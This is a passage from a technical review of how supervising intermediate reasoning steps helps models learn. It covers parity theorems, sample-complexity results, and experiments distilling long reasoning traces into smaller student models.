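There are 70 ways to choose four positions out of eight, but about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ ways to choose 32 out of 64. With 64 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the correct set is therefore typically less than a billionth of $F$, so tiny errors in the calculation can hide it.

The running parity is much easier to learn. At position 3, it changes when, and only when, the bit is 1. At position 4, it never changes. To predict each step, the student needs only the previous step and one bit, and its loss falls with every position it works out, even if it is still wrong about the others. The string above shows that positions 1, 3 and 7 count and that position 4 does not. It doesn't show whether the four positions that hold zeros count, but after five random strings, the chance that a given position has held a zero every time is only 1 in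 32.

### What the parity theorems prove

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved the first positive result of this kind for neural networks in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*. Their steps give the parity of pairs of relevant bits, then of pairs of pairs, and so on. With these steps, a simple recurrent network, which reads a string one bit at a time, learns parity in a number of updates that grows only polynomially with the string's length. They extended the result to every yes-or-no task that a computer can solve in polynomial time, because the result of each logical operation can serve as a step. Each step must depend on only a few earlier results, since the amount of training their theorem requires grows exponentially with that number.

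They also proved a limit on how far errors can add up at test time, when the student works from its own steps. The chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of each step's chance of error when the earlier steps are correct. With eight steps and a 1% chance of error at each, at most 8% of the answers are wrong. With 100 such steps, the limit is 100%, so the theorem no longer guarantees any correct answers.

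In their experiments, a transformer the size of BERT-base easily learned 32-bit parity when it was trained on the intermediate steps. Without them, it had learned nothing after more than two million updates.

Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer supervised on the steps can learn parity in a single gradient update, given somewhat more than $d^2$ examples for strings of $d$ bits. But they built the parity of two bits into the model, so it only had to learn which positions to combine. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves a similar result for the simpler version of parity in which every position counts.

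A student trained only on labels can fail even when its network can represent the solution. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can represent parity without writing any steps, but that learning it from labels takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of positions that affect the answer. With steps, the number of examples is roughly proportional to the length of the string. In experiments on 100-bit strings, a one-layer transformer trained with steps succeeded with 20 to 100 relevant positions, while one trained without steps failed to learn the task within its budget of examples even with four.

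### Extra tokens without supervision on the steps

One of Kim and Suzuki's experiments bears directly on the extra-computation explanation. They trained one-layer transformers on 100,000 strings of 64 bits, where only 32 of the bits affected the correct answer. One model generated 31 values in sequence, but its loss depended only on the last value, which was its answer. It could do the same kind of serial computation as a model trained on steps, yet its error stayed at chance level.

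A model solved the problem when it trained on the steps with the correct earlier steps in its input. A second model was also trained to predict the correct steps, but it worked from its own earlier steps instead. It got better at predicting the steps but never predicted the answer better than chance, because mistakes in early steps spoiled the later ones. It succeeded when Kim and Suzuki added a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones were reliable.

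As with filler tokens, then, the room to compute was not enough without training on intermediate results.

### How hard is the task without steps?

Parity is not hard for computers in general. As Kim and Suzuki point out, Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the relevant positions from roughly as many examples as there are bits. That method fails if some labels are randomly wrong. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty of this noisy version as a foundational assumption in cryptography.

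The results about label-only training on ordinary parity need no unproved assumption, but they apply only to certain kinds of training:

- Wies and colleagues' result applies to gradient descent that uses the full data for every update. They note that it does not hold for stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time and can learn parity from a specially designed starting point.
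- Kim and Suzuki's result assumes small errors in the gradient, chosen in the most damaging way. They point out that the earlier theorem behind Wies and colleagues' result needs a similar assumption.
- Wen and colleagues' result limits the student's memory and the number of times it can go through the data.

The last restriction matters in practice. When Wen and colleagues trained transformers on labels alone for 1,000 passes over 10,000 examples, almost all learned a 20-bit parity with six relevant positions. Training with the steps took five passes. Oddly, one label-only model succeeded with 50,000 examples but failed with a million. Repetition can therefore sometimes replace the steps, but it takes many more passes.

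### Do steps save examples or computation?

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies this question for a much wider range of tasks. In its framework, one unknown rule produces each new token from the text so far, and the $T$-th new token is the answer. The paper measures how varied the set of possible rules is by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way.

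For a fixed VC dimension, they proved that the number of examples needed from labels alone can grow in proportion to $T$, while with steps it grows no faster than $\log T$. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, improved the second result by proving that with steps the number need not grow with $T$ at all. They also found that without steps almost any rate of growth is possible, from none to proportional, depending on the set of possible rules, so steps save many examples on some long tasks and few on others.

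Joshi and colleagues consider the saving in computation perhaps the biggest advantage of supervising the steps. In their main example, each new bit is 1 if a weighted sum of the last $d$ bits reaches a threshold. When the steps are visible, each one gives a linear inequality in the weights, and linear programming finds suitable weights in polynomial time. A learner that sees only the answer has to find weights that produce the right answer after all $T$ steps. Joshi and colleagues proved that, under a standard hardness assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this in general.

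The assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn threshold circuits (shallow networks of weighted votes) of some fixed depth. It would follow from any of several better-known assumptions, including the security of RSA encryption and the hardness of refuting random logic formulas. Wies and colleagues' claim that some tasks can't be learned in polynomial time without supervision on the steps also depends on assumptions of this kind.

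*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) discusses the recent refutation of a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) gives the new running time as $2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ for $n$ variables, which is only slightly below exponential and far above polynomial. The refutation does not affect the theorems about steps, because they need only rule out polynomial-time learning.

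### How much information do the steps add?

*CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) measures what the steps add to the labels. It opens with the question of whether 8.9 or 8.10 is larger. A student that reads the digits after the point as whole numbers chooses 8.10. For 8.9 and 8.95, the same wrong rule gives the right answer, so the label can't expose it. A correct rationale would rewrite 8.9 as 8.90, which does not fit the wrong rule.

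To generalise this, let $h_*$ be the correct rule and $h$ another candidate. Both produce steps and an answer for every problem $x$. The information that separates them is

$$I(h_*, h) = -\ln \Pr_x\left[\,h \text{ and } h_* \text{ give the same steps and the same answer}\,\right]$$

The CoT information $I(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest such value among all candidates that give wrong answers on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of problems. It therefore measures how easily the data exposes the bad rule that is hardest to detect. If there are $|\mathcal{H}|$ candidates, a learner that chooses any rule consistent with all its examples will, with probability at least $1-\delta$, have an error of at most $\varepsilon$ after

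$$m = \frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}$$

examples. For label-only training, the standard formula has $\varepsilon$ in place of $I(\varepsilon)$. Suppose the hardest bad rule to detect gives wrong answers on 1% of problems but differs somewhere in its steps or answer on half of them. Then $I(\varepsilon)$ is about 0.69, and one example with steps is worth about 69 with labels alone. Altabaa and colleagues also proved a matching kind of lower limit, so a learner can't avoid the dependence on $I(\varepsilon)$ by being cleverer. These results need no hardness assumption, but they ignore how long it takes to find a consistent rule.

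Parity shows how much that omission matters. A learner might need to identify, with 95% confidence, which 32 positions in a 64-bit string determine the label. Two different sets of positions give the same label half the time, so each label provides $\ln 2$ of information, and 65 examples are enough. When the examples also show the running parities, even the most similar sets, which differ in two positions, match only when both of those bits are zero, a quarter of the time. That doubles the information per example, so in principle the steps only halve the number of examples needed, to 33. Yet Kim and Suzuki's label-only model learned nothing from 100,000 examples, so almost all the benefit of steps on parity comes from making the rule easier to find.

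CoT information is also the main theoretical support for the extra training signal explanation. The definition applies even if the steps come after the answer or the student doesn't write them at test time, so it also covers answer-first training and Hsieh and colleagues' separate tasks. The steps must be linked to the answer, though, because they add no information about it if a student can learn the two as unrelated skills. The definition also allows the "steps" to be any text that depends on the problem, including 15 disconnected words, so it can't be used to distinguish the extra training signal explanation from label-relevant cues.

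### What the theory predicts for corrupted steps

Random errors should slow learning without preventing it. Suppose each value of the running parity is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others. Then 58% of the time, two neighbouring values are both right or both wrong ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), and comparing them correctly shows whether the parity changed. That is better than chance, so with enough examples a student can work out which positions count. Altabaa and colleagues' lower limit for noisy steps implies that more noise can require more examples. This fits Havrilla and Iyer's results with corrupted digits.

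Missing steps may do more damage. If the running parity appears only after every second bit, two relevant bits can fall between consecutive values. Neither bit alone then helps predict the change, and larger gaps make the training more like training on labels alone.

Swapped traces should not help at all, because the running parity of a different string contains no information about which positions count. They could even do harm, as Altabaa and colleagues show with an extreme case in which the student can fit the answers but not the steps. If training counts an example as wrong whenever any part of it is wrong, every candidate rule scores equally badly, including one that always gives the right answer. Ordinary training scores each token separately, so the harm should be milder. The slight harm from swapped traces on iGSM fits this prediction, but the large gain in mazes does not, and none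 of these theorems explains it.

Correct traces can also be a problem if they come from different sources. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) proved that when sources always agree on the answer but reach it by different steps, a mixture of their traces can be too hard for any polynomial-time algorithm to learn from, even if the traces of any single source would be easy. If the sources are mixed at random, a small set of traces from just one of them makes the task easy again. This is a worst-case result, and practical mixtures may be much easier to learn from. The proof also relies on a cryptographic assumption, and either of two is enough. The first concerns lattice problems and is in some doubt, because a contested draft from August 2026 claims a fast quantum algorithm for a related problem. The second concerns pseudorandom generators, so the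 theorem could still hold even if that claim is correct.

### Why commonsense questions are different

The parity theorems apply to a student that starts with no knowledge of the task, trains on correct steps that all follow one rule, and writes those steps itself at test time. Multi-step arithmetic, such as the longer iGSM problems, comes closest to meeting these conditions.

The baseball question is very different from parity because single words such as "bodybuilder" and "faster" help to predict the answer, and a pretrained student knows something about both. With labels alone, Phi-1.5 did far better than guessing on QuaRel, so it did not face the kind of barrier that keeps a parity student at chance. CoT information could explain why answer-first rationales improved its performance further, but no one has measured CoT information for natural rationales. Measuring it would require a list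 of the rules that a pretrained student might learn.

Wen and colleagues looked for a link to ordinary text by measuring attention in Qwen2-7B, a pretrained model. The model concentrated its attention on fewer tokens when it read GSM8K problems with worked solutions than when it read them with only the answers. This suggests that each step in real solutions depends on only a few earlier tokens, as the theorems require. Attention was even more concentrated in a version of the model with further training on mathematics, but that training changed much more than the number of worked solutions the model had seen. Neither comparison tested whether the steps had made the problems easier to learn.

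## What do small models take from the long traces of reasoning models?

Small models seem to learn mainly a way of working, in which they write at length, check results and change course when an approach fails. Students with 7 billion parameters or more can gain from long traces even when many details in them are wrong. Students with up to 3 billion parameters often do better with short solutions, and many recent students get worse at mathematics after training on either long traces or short solutions. It is harder to tell whether long traces teach a student new procedures or draw out habits it already had from pretraining, but the gains from a few thousand traces look more like existing habits being drawn out.

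### Distilling DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 learned to write long traces through reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on R1's output can give other models much of this ability with less compute. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 R1 traces for mathematics and programming problems. The model's accuracy rose from 16.7% to 56.7% on the 2024 AIME and from 47.6% to 60.3% on OlympiadBench. Training low-rank adapters, which changed fewer than 5% of the parameters, worked about as well as training the whole model.

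The most detailed ablations of long traces use a 32-billion-parameter student. That is not small by the standards of earlier distillation work, but it is much smaller than R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

In those ablations, the student trained on 4,618 traces with correct answers from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. Its average response to an AIME problem grew from 825 tokens to 15,902, and it used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" about 261 times per response, having almost never used them before. Training the same student on short worked solutions lowered its scores on all four mathematics tests. Those solutions came from a public dataset rather than from QwQ, so length was not the only difference.

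### Wrong details and broken order

Li, Cao and colleagues altered either the content of the steps in the traces, such as their digits, or the structure, meaning which steps appeared and in what order. A separate model split each trace into steps wherever the reasoning turned back, began a check or otherwise changed direction. The structural changes left intact the final solution written after the trace. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

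| Training traces | Accuracy (%) | Change from before distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 66.3 | +12.1 |
| All with wrong final answers | 63.1 | +8.9 |
| 50% of digits randomised | 64.2 | +10.0 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 | +7.8 |
| All digits randomised | 2.7 | −51.5 |
| All sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0 | +8.8 |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3 | +8.1 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | +1.9 |
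| 33% of steps deleted | 62.3 | +8.1 |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5 | −0.7 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the solution | 49.5 | −4.7 |
| 33% of steps replaced from other problems | 63.7 | +9.5 |
| All steps replaced from other problems | 44.5 | −9.7 |

(The paper gives the average before distillation as 56.7%, but the four scores it lists average 54.2%.)

The paper concludes that structure is critical and that content has minimal impact, but its table supports a weaker claim. Training on traces with wrong answers lowered the student's score by 3.2 points, about a quarter of what it had gained from distillation. Structural changes to a third of the steps lowered the score about as much as altering the content did. Structural changes did much more harm only when they affected most of the trace, and randomising every digit did more harm than any of them.

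The results for digits also have a simple explanation in which content still matters. As in Havrilla and Iyer's addition experiments, the correct digit is still the most probable when 70% of the digits are random, but not when all are. Similarly, a trace with a wrong final answer may contain many correct steps before its first mistake.

Some of the smaller differences are probably noise, since two of the four tests have only 30 and 40 problems. For example, removing a fifth of the sentences with words like "wait" gave a lower score than removing all of them (62.3% against 63.0%).

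After training on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted, the student wrote nine times as many tokens as before distillation and used words like "wait" 45 times as often, but its accuracy did not improve. So extra tokens and reflective words were not enough by themselves to produce the gain. When every step was deleted, the student still had a correct and fairly detailed solution to learn from, but it did worse than before distillation.

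It is less clear why broken order does so much damage. More than 92% of the responses from a student trained on fully shuffled steps began with a phrase that checked or rejected earlier work, although there was none. The student trained on steps from other problems referred to cases it had never introduced. Both had learned to write badly, much like Wadhwa and colleagues' reasoning-first students with shuffled rationales. The two students' low scores therefore don't measure how much the correct order would have taught them.

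### Deleting steps from two teachers' traces

How much a missing step matters depends on the teacher. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected traces for the same roughly 500,000 mathematics problems from a later version of R1 and from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They kept only traces with correct answers and trained four students on each set. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

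| Student | R1 traces (%) | gpt-oss traces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

They then deleted a random 10% of the steps from each trace and retrained two of the students. Accuracy fell much more for students of gpt-oss than for students of R1, and some of the R1 students' scores rose. With Qwen3-8B, they found the same contrast after deleting 20% and 30% of the steps. Deleting 20% of R1's steps raised Qwen3-8B's score on BeyondAIME, a set of very hard problems, by a little over one percentage point, or about 5% of its original value.

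The likely reason is that R1's traces contain more steps that lead nowhere. In a sample of 100 problems, R1 used about 260 steps per trace and gpt-oss about 113. Li, Xi and colleagues had another model label each step, and it labelled 33.3% of R1's steps as proposing a new idea, compared with 22.5% of gpt-oss's. After one proposal, R1 immediately made another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. Randomly deleting part of an R1 trace therefore often removes an idea that the trace never develops, while deleting part of a gpt-oss trace is more likely to break a chain of deductions.

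The student models picked up these habits. Qwen3-8B moved from one untested proposal to the next more often when trained on R1's traces than when trained on gpt-oss's. In one example, it begins sentence after sentence with "Perhaps" while looking for where two parabolas cross.

To test whether this habit was harmful, the researchers kept the half of R1's traces with the smallest share of steps containing words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". Qwen3-8B's average rose from 57.4% to 59.6%. With the other half, it fell to 56.2%. Length does not explain this result, because removing the longest fifth of the traces lowered the average to 54.5%. But the two halves may cover different kinds of problem, since traces that often branch probably come from problems where the right approach is hard to see.

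These results narrow the claim that structure matters. A student can do without many of the steps in a long trace if those steps are side branches. This fits the finding by Li, Cao and colleagues that a student kept two-thirds of its gain when trained on traces with 33% of the steps deleted.

### Keeping only the beginning and the end

Random deletion leaves many small gaps. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, instead removed one continuous stretch from the middle. This left the beginning, where the model usually sets out the problem, and the end, where it settles on an answer. The table shows average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA.

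| Student | Full trace | Beginning only | End only | Beginning and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.5 | 73.7 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.0 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 60.0 |

Students trained without the middle of the trace did slightly better than those trained on all of it. Most of the 32-billion-parameter student's gain came from the AIME, where the difference was between one and two problems out of 30. Leaving out the middle did not hurt any of the students, but the two smaller ones lost several points when they trained only on the end.

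Hwang and colleagues suggest that a student can fill the gap from its own knowledge. They had a pretrained model rewrite one part of a trace, then measured its perplexity on the original answer, which is lower when the model predicts the answer better. Perplexity was 1.54 with the original trace, 1.52 with a rewritten middle, 1.56 with a rewritten beginning and 1.58 with a rewritten end. The differences are in the expected order but tiny. The end of a trace also tends to state the answer, so rewriting it would affect the result even if it contained no useful reasoning.

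### Small students and long traces

Most of the students discussed so far had at least 7 billion parameters. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared ten students with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They trained each one on the MATH problems with either long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview or short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics tests.

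| Student | Long traces (%) | Short solutions (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 |
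| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 |

Small models often learn less from long traces than from short solutions, a pattern called the small model learnability gap. Size doesn't fully explain the gap, which was much smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics than for the general model of the same size. One suspected reason is that small students often lack the knowledge to follow a long trace. Training on one long trace for every four short solutions worked better than training on either kind alone, and raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's score to 45.9%.

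In *MI-Distillation*, Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the same crossover on MATH-500. Short solutions were better at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and long traces were marginally better at 7 billion. They also measured the gradients from each kind of text, which show how hard the text pushes on the student's parameters. In one part of the attention mechanism, long traces increased the total size of the gradient from 1.60 to 1.68 in the smallest student and from 2.08 to 3.36 in the largest. From 3 billion parameters upwards, the gradients also became concentrated in fewer directions. The researchers infer that larger students turn long traces into stronger and more coherent updates. That may be so, but such updates do not necessarily make the student better.

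They then made a range of teachers between the two extremes by averaging the parameters of a reasoning model, $\theta_R$, and a short-answer model, $\theta_I$:

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_R + \lambda\,\theta_I$$

The teacher writes long traces at $\lambda = 0$ and shorter ones as $\lambda$ rises. The best 3-billion-parameter students usually came from a teacher with an intermediate $\lambda$.

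None of these comparisons shows that the students improved. Kajitsuka and colleagues used the same public data and training settings as Li, Yue and colleagues, and found that distillation usually made students worse at mathematics. Much of the learnability gap on mathematics is therefore a difference in how much the students got worse. The cause is not yet known, but students trained with fewer parameter updates declined less on MATH-500, which suggests that fine-tuning overwrites some of their existing abilities.

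The gap also looks less general on tasks where distillation does help. Kajitsuka and colleagues examined ten puzzle-like tasks of this kind and found only two where the smallest students did better with short solutions and larger students did not. When they compared a small teacher with a large one, the corresponding pattern appeared in eight of eleven tasks. The test sets had only about 100 questions each, and most results come from a single run, so the result for any one task is uncertain.

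The large gains that Li, Cao and colleagues found do not contradict this. They chose competition problems and other hard questions for training, while the MATH training set contains many problems that a recent model can already solve.

### Failed steps and unfamiliar writing

If side branches are of little use, removing them should help small students. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* with failed steps, which are steps on a path that the trace later abandons. They trained three students of 1 to 7 billion parameters on either 10,000 R1 traces with failed steps or 10,000 without. Students trained on the traces without failed steps generally did better, and their responses were shorter. But R1 probably abandons more paths on harder questions, so part of the difference could come from the questions unless both sets covered the same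 ones.

A second comparison shows the size of the effect more clearly. It used Qwen2.5-7B as the student and started with 30,000 traces, of which 8,819 had failed steps.

| Training traces | Mathematics (%) | Other subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 48.7 | 70.0 |
| R1 traces | 51.8 | 56.3 |
| Traces with failed steps dropped | 50.9 | 56.4 |
| Traces with failed steps replaced by R1 traces without them | 52.7 | 57.6 |
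| The 8,819 replaced by a smaller model's traces | 51.5 | 70.5 |
| The 8,819 rewritten to suit the student | 54.2 | 71.1 |

Replacing the flawed traces with clean ones from R1 raised the mathematics score by less than a point, and dropping the flawed traces lowered it by about a point. The score for ordinary R1 traces had a standard deviation of 0.6 across training runs, so neither change is convincing evidence that failed steps matter much to this student model.

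The last column shows that training on R1 traces lowered the student's score on questions outside mathematics by nearly 14 points. Clean R1 traces hardly reduced this loss, but replacing fewer than a third of the traces with text from a 7-billion-parameter model removed it. That model belongs to the same Qwen2.5 family as the student, and the version that rewrote the traces was trained to produce text that was predictable to the student and had no failed steps. The familiarity of the text therefore probably protected the student's other abilities, rather than the absence of mistakes.

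In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) tested familiarity while keeping the questions and answers fixed. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, wrote the answers to 5,000 programming tasks. One Qwen student trained on Fable 5's own traces, and a second trained on traces that a Qwen model had written to lead up to the same answers. The second student scored higher on both programming tests, with 68.3% against 64.6% on HumanEval+ and 59.5% against 52.4% on MBPP+.

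The first result is fragile. It amounts to six of 164 problems and comes from a single training run, during which the first student's score swung from 66.5% to 33.5% and back to 64.6%. At one stage, that student led the second by ten points. The MBPP+ result held at all five checkpoints. Wang suspects that the Qwen style is easier for a Qwen student to learn, but acknowledges that the comparison does not isolate style from other features of the traces that may differ. Style is not sufficient, because a student trained on the traces and answers of Qwen3.8-Max, a much stronger model from the same family, reached only 47.0% and 24.6%.

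Wang's Qwen model had the answer when it wrote each trace. In the earlier work on mathematics, writing traces this way lowered students' scores. Wang's model may have avoided the problem because it was trained on real traces that work towards an answer. Another method of writing traces from known answers often produced traces that restated the answer instead of deriving it. When both methods used the same answers from GPT-6.1-Sol, students trained on that method's traces scored 3.7% and 6.6%, while students trained on Wang's traces scored 59.2% and 60.1%.

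### What the weights retain

*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* looks for this way of working inside the student. Kim, Jung and colleagues used averaged teachers like those in *MI-Distillation*, with three pairs of teachers and three students of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. As $\lambda$ rose, each teacher quite suddenly stopped writing long, reflective traces. The team trained the students with low-rank adapters, which limit the update $\Delta W$ of each weight matrix to 16 directions.

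Adapters trained before the teacher stopped thinking had about 5 to 8 of these directions in common. The researchers collected the shared directions as the columns of a matrix $V$ and removed them from a trained student's update:

$$\Delta W' = (I - VV^\top)\,\Delta W$$

The table gives averages over the nine combinations of student and teacher pair on MATH-500 problems. Markers are words such as "wait" and "recheck".

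| Student | Markers per 1,000 words | Tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on long traces | 22.0 | 4,820 | 13.9 |
| The same, shared directions removed | 0.6 | 1,075 | 24.7 |
| Trained on short answers | 1.6 | 1,218 | 24.3 |
| Before distillation | 0.4 | 813 | 26.9 |

Removing a few directions largely suppressed the reflective style and raised accuracy. Much of the improvement came from finishing more responses, because students trained on long traces often repeated themselves until they reached the output limit. The same removal worked on GSM8K, although the training problems all came from MATH.

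The researchers also added the shared directions to students trained on short answers. At twice their normal weight, the directions filled the early part of each response with markers. But for every teacher pair, these students completed an average of at most 13.5% of their responses, compared with 83% to 95% before the change. A student can therefore produce the signs of reflection without being able to use reflection to reach an answer.

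The evidence is too weak to call these directions the place where thinking is stored. Removing the strongest directions of the update often worked nearly as well as removing the shared set, which was clearly more specific in only one teacher pair and one other combination. With two of the three teacher pairs, removing the shared set returned the student nearly to its state before distillation, so the set may contain most of what training had changed. Thinking and length fell together in nearly every case, and only one teacher pair offers any evidence that the directions track more than the length of the solutions. None of these edits raised average accuracy above its level before distillation, so the study locates a style of writing in the weights, not an improvement in reasoning.

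### New procedures or existing habits?

These results have two possible readings. One is that the traces teach a student procedures it could not carry out before, such as how to search systematically through cases, which is procedure imitation applied to long traces. The other is that the student already learned the individual steps in pretraining, along with occasional checking and backtracking, and the traces make it use them regularly.

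The small amount of training favours the second reading. A few thousand traces and a low-rank adapter were enough for large gains in the 32-billion-parameter student. Li, Cao and colleagues point out that adapters usually do much worse than full training when a model has to absorb a lot of new knowledge. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because learning a new procedure might also need only a small change to the parameters.

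The tokens that students find hard to predict also support this view. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B had a loss below 0.1 on about 55% of the tokens in R1's traces, which means it gave each of them a probability above 90%. Li, Xi and colleagues found that after training, the highest losses were mostly on words that change or continue a line of thought, such as "another" and "thus", and seldom on the calculations. Li, Yue and colleagues similarly found that long traces mainly shifted the probabilities of words like "wait" and "but". So the student seems to need less training in performing steps than in choosing which kind of step comes next. But it made these predictions with the teacher's correct text as context, which is easier than producing a solution itself.

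Repeated sampling gives more direct evidence. Li, Cao and colleagues drew many answers per problem from each student before distillation and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. On OlympiadBench, distilled students solved about as many problems with one answer per problem as the same students had solved with 2 to 16 before distillation. Students that gained little from extra answers also gained little from the traces. These results are what one would expect if distillation makes a student do reliably what it could already do occasionally. The evidence would be stronger if they had shown that the distilled students solved the same problems, not just a similar number.

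Llama-3.1-8B is the hardest case for this reading to explain. With eight samples per problem, it solved fewer than 10% of the OlympiadBench problems, and training on 17,000 R1 traces helped it only marginally. Yet when Li, Xi and colleagues trained it on about 500,000 gpt-oss traces, it scored 53.8% on the 2024 AIME. A model that failed so consistently probably lacked some of the necessary skills, not just the habit of using them, and half a million solved problems could well have taught it new mathematics. A few thousand traces may therefore mostly change a model's habits, while several hundred thousand add new skills.

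Ablations of the traces are less conclusive than they first seem. A student that learns well from traces with wrong answers or random digits must already know a good deal of arithmetic, which supports the view that it is drawing on existing habits, although it can also average out the errors. Shuffling the steps should do harm whether or not the student already knows the procedure. It would hide the procedure from a student that needed to learn it and teach one that already knew it to check at the wrong moments.

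Studies of distilled models' internals also reach different conclusions. Kim, Jung and colleagues cite one in which distillation added new mechanisms and another in which it repurposed directions the model already had.

A pretrained student makes the two readings hard to separate because its starting point is so hard to establish. Its pretraining text may have included many worked solutions, perhaps with corrections and false starts. Sampling can show that a skill was present but can hardly show that it was absent. If a student would use a certain method successfully once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in 128 samples is

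$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{128} \approx 12\%$$

A researcher would usually conclude that the student lacked the method and credit distillation with teaching it. The distinction between teaching a method and drawing out an existing one is also less clear when a student learns to combine familiar steps in an order it has never used. Training small models from scratch on mazes or synthetic arithmetic removes the uncertainty about prior knowledge, but these models have no existing behavior for a trace to draw out.

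## What would show that a student has learned to reason?

No single test would show that a student has learned to reason, because a student can pass any one of the usual tests and fail another. Small models trained from scratch on synthetic word problems come closest to passing them all. They solve longer problems than any they trained on, usually with valid steps, and their internal states contain much of the solution plan before they write anything. But as the problems get harder, more of their correct answers come after invalid reasoning. Other small models failed almost completely when they had to combine two familiar operations in a new way.

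### Four standards

Researchers who disagree about whether a model reasons often use different standards. The manatee problem from iGSM, which takes five steps and has the answer 14, shows how these standards differ.

| Standard | What it requires in the manatee problem | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | The student answers 14 | The answer may not depend on the steps |
| Valid traces | Each of the five steps uses the right quantities and the right arithmetic | The student may have got the answer another way |
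| Success on harder or different problems | The student also solves problems with more steps than any in training | The new problems may differ only superficially |
| Matching internal computation | The student's internal states contain the number of manatees, and it uses that number in the next step | Information can be present without being used |

Most distillation studies apply only the first standard. The others are much easier to apply to synthetic problems, where a program can check each step.

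### Longer problems and shortest solutions

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) created iGSM to test whether a small model could learn to solve word problems without memorising them. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch, so the models could not have seen similar problems in earlier training. The harder version of iGSM has at least 90 trillion solution templates, which are the patterns that remain when names and numbers are ignored. No template appeared in both the training and the test problems.

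Ye and colleagues trained models on worked solutions of up to 15 operations, or up to 21 in the harder version, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was valid. In the easier version, a model solved 99% of problems with 15 operations and 77% of those with 23. In the harder version, a 12-layer model solved 84% of problems with 32 operations. These models therefore met the first three standards together most of the time.

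Their solutions were also almost always as short as possible. Suppose a problem states that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and asks for Y. The shortest solution computes X = 5 and Y = 7 and skips E. A model that computed everything it could would include E. Ye and colleagues argue that to leave E out, the model must work out which quantities it needs before it starts writing.

*An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (Davis, 2024) dismisses nearly all the conclusions of the study it criticizes. Davis finds success on the longer test problems unimpressive because they differ from the training problems only in the number of sentences. The sentences all follow one pattern, and the problems use arithmetic modulo 23, so seven children with 20 cookies each have two cookies in total. The only result Davis accepts without criticism is the one about shortest solutions.

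These objections are a good reason not to generalise from iGSM to ordinary word problems. They matter less if the question is whether a small model can learn a procedure from worked steps and repeat it more times than it did in training, because uniform problems are well suited to testing that.

### Looking for the plan inside the model

To look for planning, Ye and colleagues gave a trained model a problem followed by the name of one quantity. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal state whether the answer depended on that quantity. In the example above, the probe should predict yes for X and no for E. They kept the model's parameters fixed apart from a small change to its input layer. They also ran the probes on an untrained model to check that the information did not come from training the probe.

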